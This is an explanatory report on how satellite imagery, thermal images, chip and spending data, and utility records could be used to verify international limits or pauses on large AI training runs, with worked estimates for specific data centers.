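# Observing Power, Chips and Capital to Verify Limits on AI Training

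## What outsiders need to know about an AI training run

A training run is a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, inside a large AI model until the model predicts text or carries out tasks well. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to stop or limit the largest runs, because they think the resulting models could cause a catastrophe. A pause here means an agreed halt to training above a stated limit, and it usually leaves existing models running. Nobody can rely on such an agreement without some way to check compliance. Large runs need electricity, specialized chips and a lot of money, and outsiders can partly observe all three. How much they can learn depends first on what a run physically consists of.

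### Why a run needs so many chips

Developers measure training compute, the total amount of calculation in a run, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier run, one at the leading edge of the field, at around 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Runs in late 2026 are probably larger, but *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), reports that developers seldom publish the figure. Among the proposed agreements listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), those with a fixed ceiling on training compute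 set it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

FLOP counts the total operations in a training run and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on numbers stored in 8 bits, a coarse format that lets a chip work faster. One H100 at that speed would need about 8,000 years to match Grok 4's total, which is why developers use clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

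At each step of a training run, every chip processes a share of the data, the chips combine their results, and the software adjusts the parameters, so that every chip starts the next step from the same updated model. Combining results at every step, rather than once at the end, requires very fast links between the chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model. The main stage ran on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. A fault in one part of a cluster can stall the whole run. Reflection recorded 103 recoveries from failures during this stage, and a typical restart took about an hour. By Reflection's own counting rule, the stage used a little over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

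Erben and colleagues report that frontier runs usually last two to four months. Epoch AI finds that their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. A verifier therefore has weeks or months to notice a forbidden run, though a smaller run may leave less time, as Beam's 22-day run did.

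### Training and inference

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. One chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations by Ostrovsky's figure, so about a trillion replies would take as many operations as one frontier training run. Replies do not depend on each other, so a company can serve them from many smaller sites near its customers, but a training run is far harder to spread across sites.

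The same chips do both training and inference, however, and companies move them between the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. The research and training half consists mostly of experiments and abandoned attempts, and the final training run of a released model is a modest part of it.

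Training now also includes a lot of inference, and any rule that forbids one and permits the other has to account for this. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks, automated checks score the attempts, and the scores guide the next adjustment of the parameters. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks on this stage, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating attempts for every chip that updated the model. So around four-fifths of the chips in a large training run were technically doing inference.

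### Measuring a site

Chip models differ several-fold in speed, so raw chip counts are a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the chips' total peak speed divided by the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs 8-bit operations about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. These figures use the peak speeds listed on data sheets, and the work chips actually do can fall well short of that peak.

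Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Each of Beam's chips has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In steady running, they achieved 21% of that, or about 470 trillion. The average was 18% when slow periods after restarts are included. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for language models, so two identical clusters running for the same number of days could differ threefold in the training compute they deliver.

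An AI chip sits in a server with processors, memory and network hardware that also draw power, and the servers need switches and management machines. IT power is the capacity serving all of this computing equipment. A facility also uses power for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its electrical system. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, so a facility with no such overhead would have a PUE of 1. Published values are often averages over a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the ratio at full capacity. It assumes 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is better evidence. If an observer knows only that a site can draw 244 megawatts (MW), its estimated IT power is 203 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and 174 MW at 1.4.

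A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips shows how the measures relate. Each chip draws 1,000 watts, which is typical of current chip models, and counts as 2 H100e. The power overheads below are Epoch AI's estimates for a recent Nvidia system.

| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 100,000 chips × 2 | 200,000 H100e |
| Peak speed | 200,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
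| Speed at 40% utilization | 4.0 × 10^20 × 0.4 | 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Power of the chips alone | 100,000 × 1,000 W | 100 MW |
| Power of the servers | 100 MW × 1.53 | 153 MW |
| IT power | 153 MW × 1.14 | 174 MW |
| Total facility power | 174 MW × PUE of 1.4 | 244 MW |

This site could complete a run the size of Grok 4 in a little over five weeks. The site is not especially large; the largest in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power.

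### From money to heat

Building a site first requires capital. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The hypothetical site would cost about $6.6 billion, and few organizations can spend that much without lenders, shareholders or a finance ministry knowing.

The money buys chips, nearly all of which, at the leading edge of AI, are manufactured by one company, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan. Their memory comes mainly from three other firms, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. The chips need power, which requires substations, generators and usually permits. Practically all of the electricity becomes heat. In a modern data center, liquid flows through metal plates against the hardware and carries the heat to a stream of water. Outdoor cooling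 equipment, large enough to show in an aerial photograph, then releases the heat from the water. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists this thermal signature as one way to find undeclared sites.

A single project leaves traces in company accounts, shipping records, permit files and infrared images. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, by all three inputs: 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and about 300 MW of power. Estimates from separate traces can be checked against one another, and an owner who hides the chip purchase still has to get rid of the heat. But these are traces of a data center, and one of the same size that only answered chatbot questions would leave nearly all of them too.

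### Stocks and flows

Some figures describe a stock, which is what exists at a given moment, such as the chips in a building. Others describe a flow, which is what moved during a period, such as the chips shipped or money spent in a quarter. News reports often mix the two. The world's stock of AI chips was above 15 million H100e in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An example of a flow is Broadcom's shipments of the TPUs it supplies to Google, which were about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

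Adding up past flows of chips gives a rough estimate of the stock, which then needs two corrections. The first is for retired chips, which matters little so far because sales have grown so fast that the last two years account for a large majority of all capacity. The second is for the delay between delivery and use, which Epoch AI assumes is one quarter when it estimates what is inside a data center.

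The difference between the flow of new chips and the existing stock is basic to a pause. An agreement that stopped every chip shipment tomorrow would leave the stock where it was, and the hypothetical site above amounts to little more than 1% of the early-2026 stock. Export records and quarterly accounts show where new capacity is going, but not whether anyone has switched off existing capacity.

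### Four questions about a site

A verifier, whoever checks the agreement, can ask whether a site exists, how large it is, whether it is running, and what it is running. The verifier already knows that declared sites exist, because their owners have reported them, but has to establish whether an undeclared site exists before answering the other questions.

Outsiders can often establish that a large AI data center exists, at least when its owner is not hiding it. Epoch AI has cataloged 96 AI data centers using satellite images, permits, news and company statements. By early December 2026, it estimated that its catalog covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller sites that Epoch AI has not prioritized, so if the catalog lists no data center in a place, that is not evidence that one is hidden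 there or that none exists.

Outsiders can also estimate a site's size, though imprecisely. Epoch AI believes its estimates of a site's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so its estimate for a 100 MW site would usually be between about 70 and 140 MW.

It is harder to tell from outside whether a site is running, and observers can get only a partial answer. Thermal images can show that equipment is warm. A site's capacity gives only an upper limit on its activity. The sites in Epoch AI's catalog typically draw 60% to 80% of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. Observers need better data to distinguish a fully loaded site from a half-loaded one than to tell whether a site is running at all.

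Outside observers can learn almost nothing about what a data center is running. They can infer very little about a computation from the heat it produces. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is using a data center, since rental deals between AI developers and cloud providers tend to be secret. Cloud providers hold better evidence. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider's billing records would show whether one customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks, which would suggest a large training run. Getting those records requires the provider's help or a legal power to demand them.

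The hardest question for a verifier is whether a running site is training a model or only doing inference. The verifier would have to answer it under a pause that allows inference to continue, but not under a complete shutdown, because a site that isn't running can't be training anything.

### Five tests for any signal

Koopmanschap and Barten rate methods of detecting hidden sites by the size of the site, whether the owner is actively hiding it, and the access the method needs. Adding precision and delay gives five tests, which apply equally to shipping records, balance sheets and satellite images.

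Coverage is the share of the relevant sites, chips or spending that a method catches. It includes the detection limit, the smallest site the method can find reliably. Even a method that accounted for 95% of a stock of 15 million H100e would leave 750,000 unexplained, nearly four times the capacity of the hypothetical site. Small clusters are also hard to distinguish from other computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, which many existing data centers could supply.

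Precision is how close an estimate comes to the truth. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's chip sales data span a factor of about two. An estimate with that range is precise enough to catch someone running at ten times the permitted level, but not to tell 90% of the limit from 110%.

Delay is the time between an event and when outsiders observe it. Permit applications can reveal a site before construction starts. Companies publish quarterly accounts after they have spent the money, and a run like Beam's main stage could begin and end between two reports.

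Resistance to concealment depends on how difficult or expensive it would be for the owner to suppress or fake the signal. This test has the least evidence behind it, because the published error rates come mostly from sites whose owners file permits and talk to the press. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult but do not rule it out.

The last test of a method is how much cooperation it needs. A state can photograph any place on Earth with its own satellites, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Aircraft need access to the airspace, and electricity records need a willing utility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates satellite and aerial images as especially helpful in combination with inspections of suspect sites, which require permission to enter. The cooperation does not always have to come from the party under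 suspicion. For example, the records of where AI chips originate are in Taiwan, with the main exception of Huawei's chips, which China makes through a separate supply chain.

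## Finding data centers and sizing them from satellite images

Private companies sell detailed satellite photographs of almost any place on Earth, and buyers do not need the landowner's consent. Most are optical images, which record reflected sunlight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, gives prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten-meter resolution, in which a large data hall appears as a pale patch a few dozen pixels long. At 30-centimeter resolution, an analyst can count the fans on a cooling unit.

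The fans are useful because a site needs cooling equipment roughly in proportion to its electrical load. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate IT power from photographs and publishes its method and errors. The research firm SemiAnalysis does similar work but sells its estimates and keeps its model private.

### Finding a candidate site

Epoch AI usually first learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, which often give only a city or county. For example, its researchers learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they scanned the county on Google Earth and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

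A search for one data center sometimes turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. If they cannot find a building in satellite images, they search for documents such as permit applications, which often give a more precise address.

The written lead matters because it narrows the search from a continent to a county. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even hyperscale data centers (those of at least 50 to 100 MW) from scratch in optical images, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's catalog has still grown quickly, from an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, to 46% a year later. But a secret site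 would lack most of the leads behind that growth.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data halls and warehouses look similar from above because both are very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three kinds of equipment outside the building. Modern AI data halls have cooling units around them or on their roofs. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the hall. A substation connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists considers a building a likely warehouse if it has only trucks and loading areas around its edges.

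A data center can be hard to recognize from its building alone. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, occupies a warehouse that the company bought in March 2025. By late August, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on the site, far more cooling than a warehouse would need.

An analyst needs sharper images for some features than for others. The table combines guidance from the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI.

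| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and new buildings | Bare soil, then a large roof | 10 m | Any large construction project |
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouse |
| Substation | Gray slab with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm | Substation that serves a neighbor |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 cm | Chillers, if their fans are too small to see |
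| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large, round fans | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of many small fans | 30 cm or finer | Backup generators |

These patterns come mostly from American sites and vary elsewhere. Chinese operators often put a substation inside a rectangular building, so only the cables leaving it are visible. Some operators in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also keep theirs indoors because of the heat.

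It is harder to tell an AI data center from one that stores files or runs ordinary websites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellite images are unlikely to be enough to tell them apart, though it suggests that cooling may distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, however, uses cooling to identify AI buildings on a campus in Inner Mongolia. It counts only two of the three building zones as AI sites, because those two have the dense cooling that AI chips require.

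### Estimating power from cooling equipment

An analyst first has to identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower releases heat by evaporating water, and a few very large fans draw air through it. An air-cooled chiller uses many smaller fans to blow air across coils of refrigerant. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the diameter of the fans and the floor area of each unit.

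Epoch AI converts these measurements into a cooling capacity using manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications, with separate versions for chillers and for towers, that predicts how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

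The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling system also removes from lights and power supplies. The system's capacity therefore lies between the IT power and the total facility power, and the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. For a site with 200 MW of cooling and a peak PUE of 1.4, the IT power could be from 143 to 200 MW, depending on the overhead.

Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can make an estimate badly wrong. According to Epoch AI, one large cooling tower at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, removes about 30 MW of heat, while one of the chillers at Colossus 2 removes less than 2 MW. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water. Epoch AI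 noticed the mistake because the result was absurd, and a smaller mistake could easily go unnoticed.

The method doesn't work on buildings without visible fans to count. Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious fans outside, but a building of this type can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and sizes these buildings from other evidence. It expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power in the same space. This forecast is reasonable for companies that want the newest chips at the lowest cost, but less reliable for an owner who would accept an older or more expensive layout.

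### How accurate the estimates are

The closest published check of Epoch AI's model is for a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists their nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 211.7 MW using standard industry conversions. The model's estimate differs from that figure by less than 1%.

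However, the permit supports only the estimate of cooling capacity, not the conversion to IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW of IT power. Dividing a building's 210.5 MW of cooling capacity by 1.2, the largest overhead that fits Epoch AI's usual PUE for Google, would give 175 MW. Epoch AI evidently did not assume that the computers use all of that capacity, and spare towers may be part of the reason. Omaha is good evidence that analysts can measure cooling equipment from above, but weaker evidence that they can infer IT power from it.

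Epoch AI checks the whole calculation against reference values, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of these values. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers tuned the model partly on the same data, and the largest error was higher before they did so. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, is more useful, though about one estimate in five is off by more than that. Based on manufacturers' specifications, estimates of cooling capacity could be off by up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

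At Colossus 2, estimates from satellite images can be checked against the company's own figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 chillers in an image from September 2025, enough to support about 200 MW. SemiAnalysis had reached roughly the same figure from its own count of 119. SpaceX, whose AI division owns the site's chips, put the first cluster there at about 210 MW in a filing for its public share offering. Epoch AI takes this figure to cover only the servers, and adding network equipment brings the IT power to 239 MW, so the cooling estimate was about 16% too low. By June 2026 the estimate from cooling equipment had reached 850 MW, against an IT power of 946 MW that Epoch AI derived from the filing. This second comparison was not a blind test, because the researchers already had the company's numbers.

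Estimates improve when several kinds of evidence overlap. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from company reports and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW. A single source can leave a much wider range. For xAI's first Colossus site, which uses both cooling towers and chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

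The company Vexcel took some of the sharpest pictures, including the one of Omaha, from aircraft. If a country closed its airspace, a verifier would have to use satellite images, in which small fans are harder to count.

### Dating construction and start-up

Analysts can measure a site's size on a given day from a single satellite image and trace its construction from a series. Sentinel-2 passes over often enough to show roughly when builders cleared the land and finished each roof. It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating, because little changes outside. Analysts look for parked cars, water vapor above cooling towers and colored smudges on the fans. The smudges appear because many imaging satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, and a spinning blade moves in that time, so its colors don't line up.

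Huawei's Horinger campus, near the city of Hohhot, is a good example because the company does not publish a running account of its progress. These are the main steps in Epoch AI's timeline:

| Date | Evidence | Operational IT power |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones after an official ceremony | 0 MW |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 looks complete; Building 4 still lacks several cooling towers; Buildings 2 and 5 are shells | 0 MW |
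| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 has colored smudges on some cooling-tower fans | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor rises above some of Building 1's towers; there is none above Building 4, where a crane is still at work | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 looks complete, with smudges on some fans and cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 looks complete, with smudges on some fans | 170 MW |

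The first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, and the campus's power then quadrupled in 14 months. Epoch AI expects Building 2 to bring the campus to 216 MW in late December 2026. It bases that date on a local government announcement in September that the building had passed a completion step, and allows three months after that for installing servers.

Deciding whether a data center is operational takes a good deal of judgment. Turning fans show that a cooling system is running, but this could also happen during tests before the servers are in full use, so Epoch AI looks for more than one sign. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, on a site in Utah, treats two buildings as operational because many of their fans have smudges and there are cars at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, on a site in Alabama, reports smudges on a few fans but also construction equipment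 and unfinished ground nearby, and counts the site at 0 MW. For the first Omaha building, Epoch AI had no direct sign of operation. It dated the start of operations to April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five.

The gaps between images limit how precisely anyone can tell when a data center started running. Horinger's Building 5 was nearly complete in the image of May 12, 2026, and running in the image of August 18, so it could have started at almost any point in those 14 weeks. That is about as long as a frontier training run, so a verifier with the same images might not learn that a building had opened until a run there was nearly over. Epoch AI lists just seven high-resolution images of Horinger over almost three years. A government could narrow the gaps by buying or taking many more, but clouds would still hide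 some sites for long periods.

### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists checked public announcements against images of a site in Ajman, in the UAE. Khazna Data Centers, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the project on October 15, 2024, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said that work had already begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day confirms this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground. A sharper image from a month later shows that the strip was the start of a road.

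Satellite images contradict Khazna's next claim, made on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and images from late May and June show what are probably concrete slabs still being laid. The metal frame was only nearing completion in late August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the announcement was optimistic, or timed to make the project look further along than it was.

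The opening date slipped as well. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, and later said the first phase would be completed in December 2026. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so the first date was never very likely. An analyst who relied on the original announcement would have credited the UAE with 100 MW of new capacity more than a year too early.

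Elon Musk similarly announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI published a satellite image showing only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site approached a gigawatt of IT power by mid-June.

Khazna and Musk both had reasons to exaggerate, whereas a country breaking a pause would want its sites to look small or idle. Cooling equipment is better evidence against exaggeration than against concealment. A site without enough cooling for a gigawatt cannot run at that level for long, but one with little visible cooling may be small or may have a design like Amazon's.

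### The dispute over what imagery is worth

In late 2024, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site contains, what type they are or how much power they consume. The study agrees that optical images cannot show anything indoors, but argues that they still provide independent evidence of construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

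Heim and Pilz are right that satellite images can't confirm which chips a data center uses. The three finished buildings at Omaha have the same estimated IT power, yet Epoch AI estimates that the first has 40,000 H100e and the third about 111,000, because it assumes that Google put newer chips in the third. It bases that assumption on sales data and the building's opening date.

The number of chips is almost as hard to establish. Photographs taken before the roof goes on can show the planned layout of the rows of racks, the frames that hold the servers, but not how many racks the owner later fills. For Horinger, Epoch AI scales down each building's capacity using a reported figure that about 76% of racks in the surrounding development zone are occupied. If that figure is wrong, the estimate of computing capacity will be wrong too, even if the researchers counted the fans correctly.

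The objection is weaker on power, if we distinguish capacity from consumption. Epoch AI's results since 2024 show that analysts can usually estimate capacity well enough to rank the world's largest sites or notice that one has doubled, at least when the owner isn't hiding anything. They can't estimate consumption from optical images, because they can count fans but can't tell how fast they turn. The Federation of American Scientists itself concludes that these images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and recommends research on thermal images.

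A government trying to hide a site would be a more serious problem than any of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that a determined state could disguise the difference in cooling fairly easily, and notes that some H100s need only air cooling. It recommends monitoring data center construction but relying more on tracking the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site of 10,000 H100e, which gives off about 10 MW of heat, to have rows of cooling towers or large chillers that a satellite could pick out, but these signs are less clear at smaller sites.

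Optical images would be most useful for an agreement that froze the size of declared sites. The verifier could count each site's cooling units in an image from the first day and recount them every few weeks. An error in the estimated capacity of each unit would hardly matter, because it would be the same in every count. New halls and rows of chillers would be easy to see. But an owner could still replace old chips with newer ones inside the same building. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, that could nearly triple a building's computing capacity without changing its IT power or anything visible from above.

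## Heat, grid and permit records as evidence of operation

Electricity use is better evidence than a photograph of whether a finished data center is running. A utility usually meters the incoming power, that power leaves as heat, and any generators that provide main or backup power often need a permit.

### What thermal cameras can resolve

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A thermal camera measures this radiation, and software converts it into a temperature after correcting for the surface material and the air between the surface and the camera. The camera doesn't need sunlight and works well at night, when roofs and roads have lost much of the day's warmth and running machinery stands out. Clouds block its view.

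America's Landsat satellites provide free thermal images at about 100 meters per pixel, with 16 days between passes, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat. Each pixel averages the temperature of everything inside it, so a row of chillers that is 20°C warmer than its surroundings and fills a twentieth of a pixel would raise the reading by only about 1°C. A sunlit roof next door could easily hide that. Wind can also make the source of the heat unclear. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) used Landsat 7 images, with 60-meter pixels, to look for activity at a nuclear site, and warned that wind can carry warm air 120 to 150 meters, from one reactor to the next.

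Coarser images can mislead. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) reported in *The data heat island effect* that land surfaces around data centers warm by about 2°C on average once the sites open. They used a NASA sensor with pixels 500 meters to a kilometer wide. The blogger Andy Masley replied that the sensor was mostly recording hot roofs and parking lots. He calculated that 25,000 square meters of roof and paving, 20°C warmer than the grass they replaced, would raise a 500-meter pixel's average temperature by the same 2°C.

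Waste heat is a much weaker explanation. Even if all the heat from a 100 MW site reached the ground within 1.6 kilometers, it would add only 12.5 watts per square meter. Masley calculates that the warming reported at that distance would need at least 15, and most of the heat rises into the air anyway. Masley can't explain why temperatures jumped when sites opened rather than during construction. The rebuttal is still convincing on the main point, and a verifier could not use images this coarse to tell whether servers are on.

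The British company SatVu takes thermal images at 3.5 meters per pixel, so about 800 of its pixels fit into one Landsat thermal pixel. In December 2025 it released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows separate warm patches over rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, which SatVu says reveal which parts of the site are active. The company didn't name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that Rockdale is home to a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms. That figure is the mine's known consumption, not an estimate from the image. The image was about two years old when released, because SatVu's only satellite of this type had failed in December 2023.

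Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, so surveying Texas would take more than 40,000 scenes. Images this sharp are suited to checking a known address rather than searching a country.

### Measuring megawatts from heat

No published study appears to have estimated a data center's power from thermal images and reported the error. The closest work is on power plants and industrial cooling towers.

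The calculation is easiest when a plant warms a stream of water. The heat released is the flow of water multiplied by its temperature rise and heat capacity, so one cubic meter per second that leaves 10°C warmer carries away about 42 MW. *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project* describes a US satellite that photographed a nuclear plant's cooling lake in 2000, and explains that analysts can work out a plant's energy output from such images, but they also need to know the flow. In January 2017, a plume of ice-free water below a North Korean reactor convinced analysts that the reactor was very likely running. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2017) concluded that analysts could not estimate its power without measuring the flow or the temperature rise.

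Most data centers release their heat into the air, which makes it harder to measure. Much of the heat from a cooling tower leaves in water vapor and does not appear as a higher temperature. The measured temperatures also need correcting, by roughly 1 to 9°C according to *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009). An error of that size is serious when the exhaust may be only 10 or 20°C warmer than the surrounding air.

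Changes in power are easier to detect. In *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, infrared images clearly showed the plume above a cooling tower getting cooler as operators shut down a reactor at the nuclear power station in Georgia. The researchers also estimated the plume's volume from ordinary video. Their estimates were typically 20% to 30% higher than their simulations predicted, and in one case twice as high.

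The most accurate result comes from visible-light photographs of cooling-tower plumes. *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images* (Sobecki, 2023) used them to estimate the towers' power with an average error of 6% to 12%, depending on the weather data. That accuracy would be excellent for a data center, but many AI sites use air-cooled chillers, which produce no plume.

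SatVu has shown that it can see a site start up. Its *Use case* compares images of the North Korean reactors from late 2023. The images showed little heat on October 28, haze made the signals hard to read on November 17, and warm water and two warm reactors were clearly visible by November 23. The company's claims about data centers go further. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers to detect when a site goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement, and to check whether an operator's capacity claim fits the heat. It promises to do this regardless of weather, although haze affected the November 17 reactor image. It gives no dated case of a data center starting up, no measurement in megawatts and no error rate.

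### Grid records

The utility that supplies a data center has the best evidence of whether the center is running. The utility's meters record each site's electricity use, often hourly. Under a complete shutdown, a declared site should draw little more than its lights and security systems need, and a utility could spot a violation within a day.

Outsiders rarely see this data. In Memphis, the head of the local utility signed a nondisclosure agreement with xAI while they planned the power supply for its first Colossus data center, as Wittenberg reported in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* (2025). The city council learned of the deal only when Elon Musk announced it in June 2024, as did the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company whose board had to approve any request above 100 MW. But in May 2025 the utility published figures showing that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked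 for another 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists used these figures to check its reading of satellite images.

A developer that wants a large grid connection has to request one, often years before it needs the power. These interconnection requests give a location, a size and a target date, but many of the projects are never built. A developer can ask several utilities to supply one data center and build wherever it gets the best offer, so the same project may appear in the records of three states. Utilities and regulators are trying to screen out speculative requests with special terms for large customers, as Martucci reported in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026). These terms typically include deposits and minimum payments. Martucci lists the utilities' profit model among the obstacles. American utilities generally earn a return on what they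 build, which gives them some reason to accept an optimistic forecast.

Grid operators combine expected projects into public forecasts of demand, which speculative requests can inflate. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a standards body, that late connections also distort these forecasts. The forecasts cover whole regions, so they can't show whether a particular site exists or is operating.

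Statistics on past consumption are more reliable but just as coarse. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from roughly 3% to 23% in ten years, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). The article also cites a Harvard-led estimate that 403 US data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of 23 MW each, which doesn't distinguish a small site from one fifty times larger.

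The US government does not have its own complete count of data centers. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), its energy statistics agency, tried to survey cryptocurrency mines in 2024 but stopped after two mining companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot studies of data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey.

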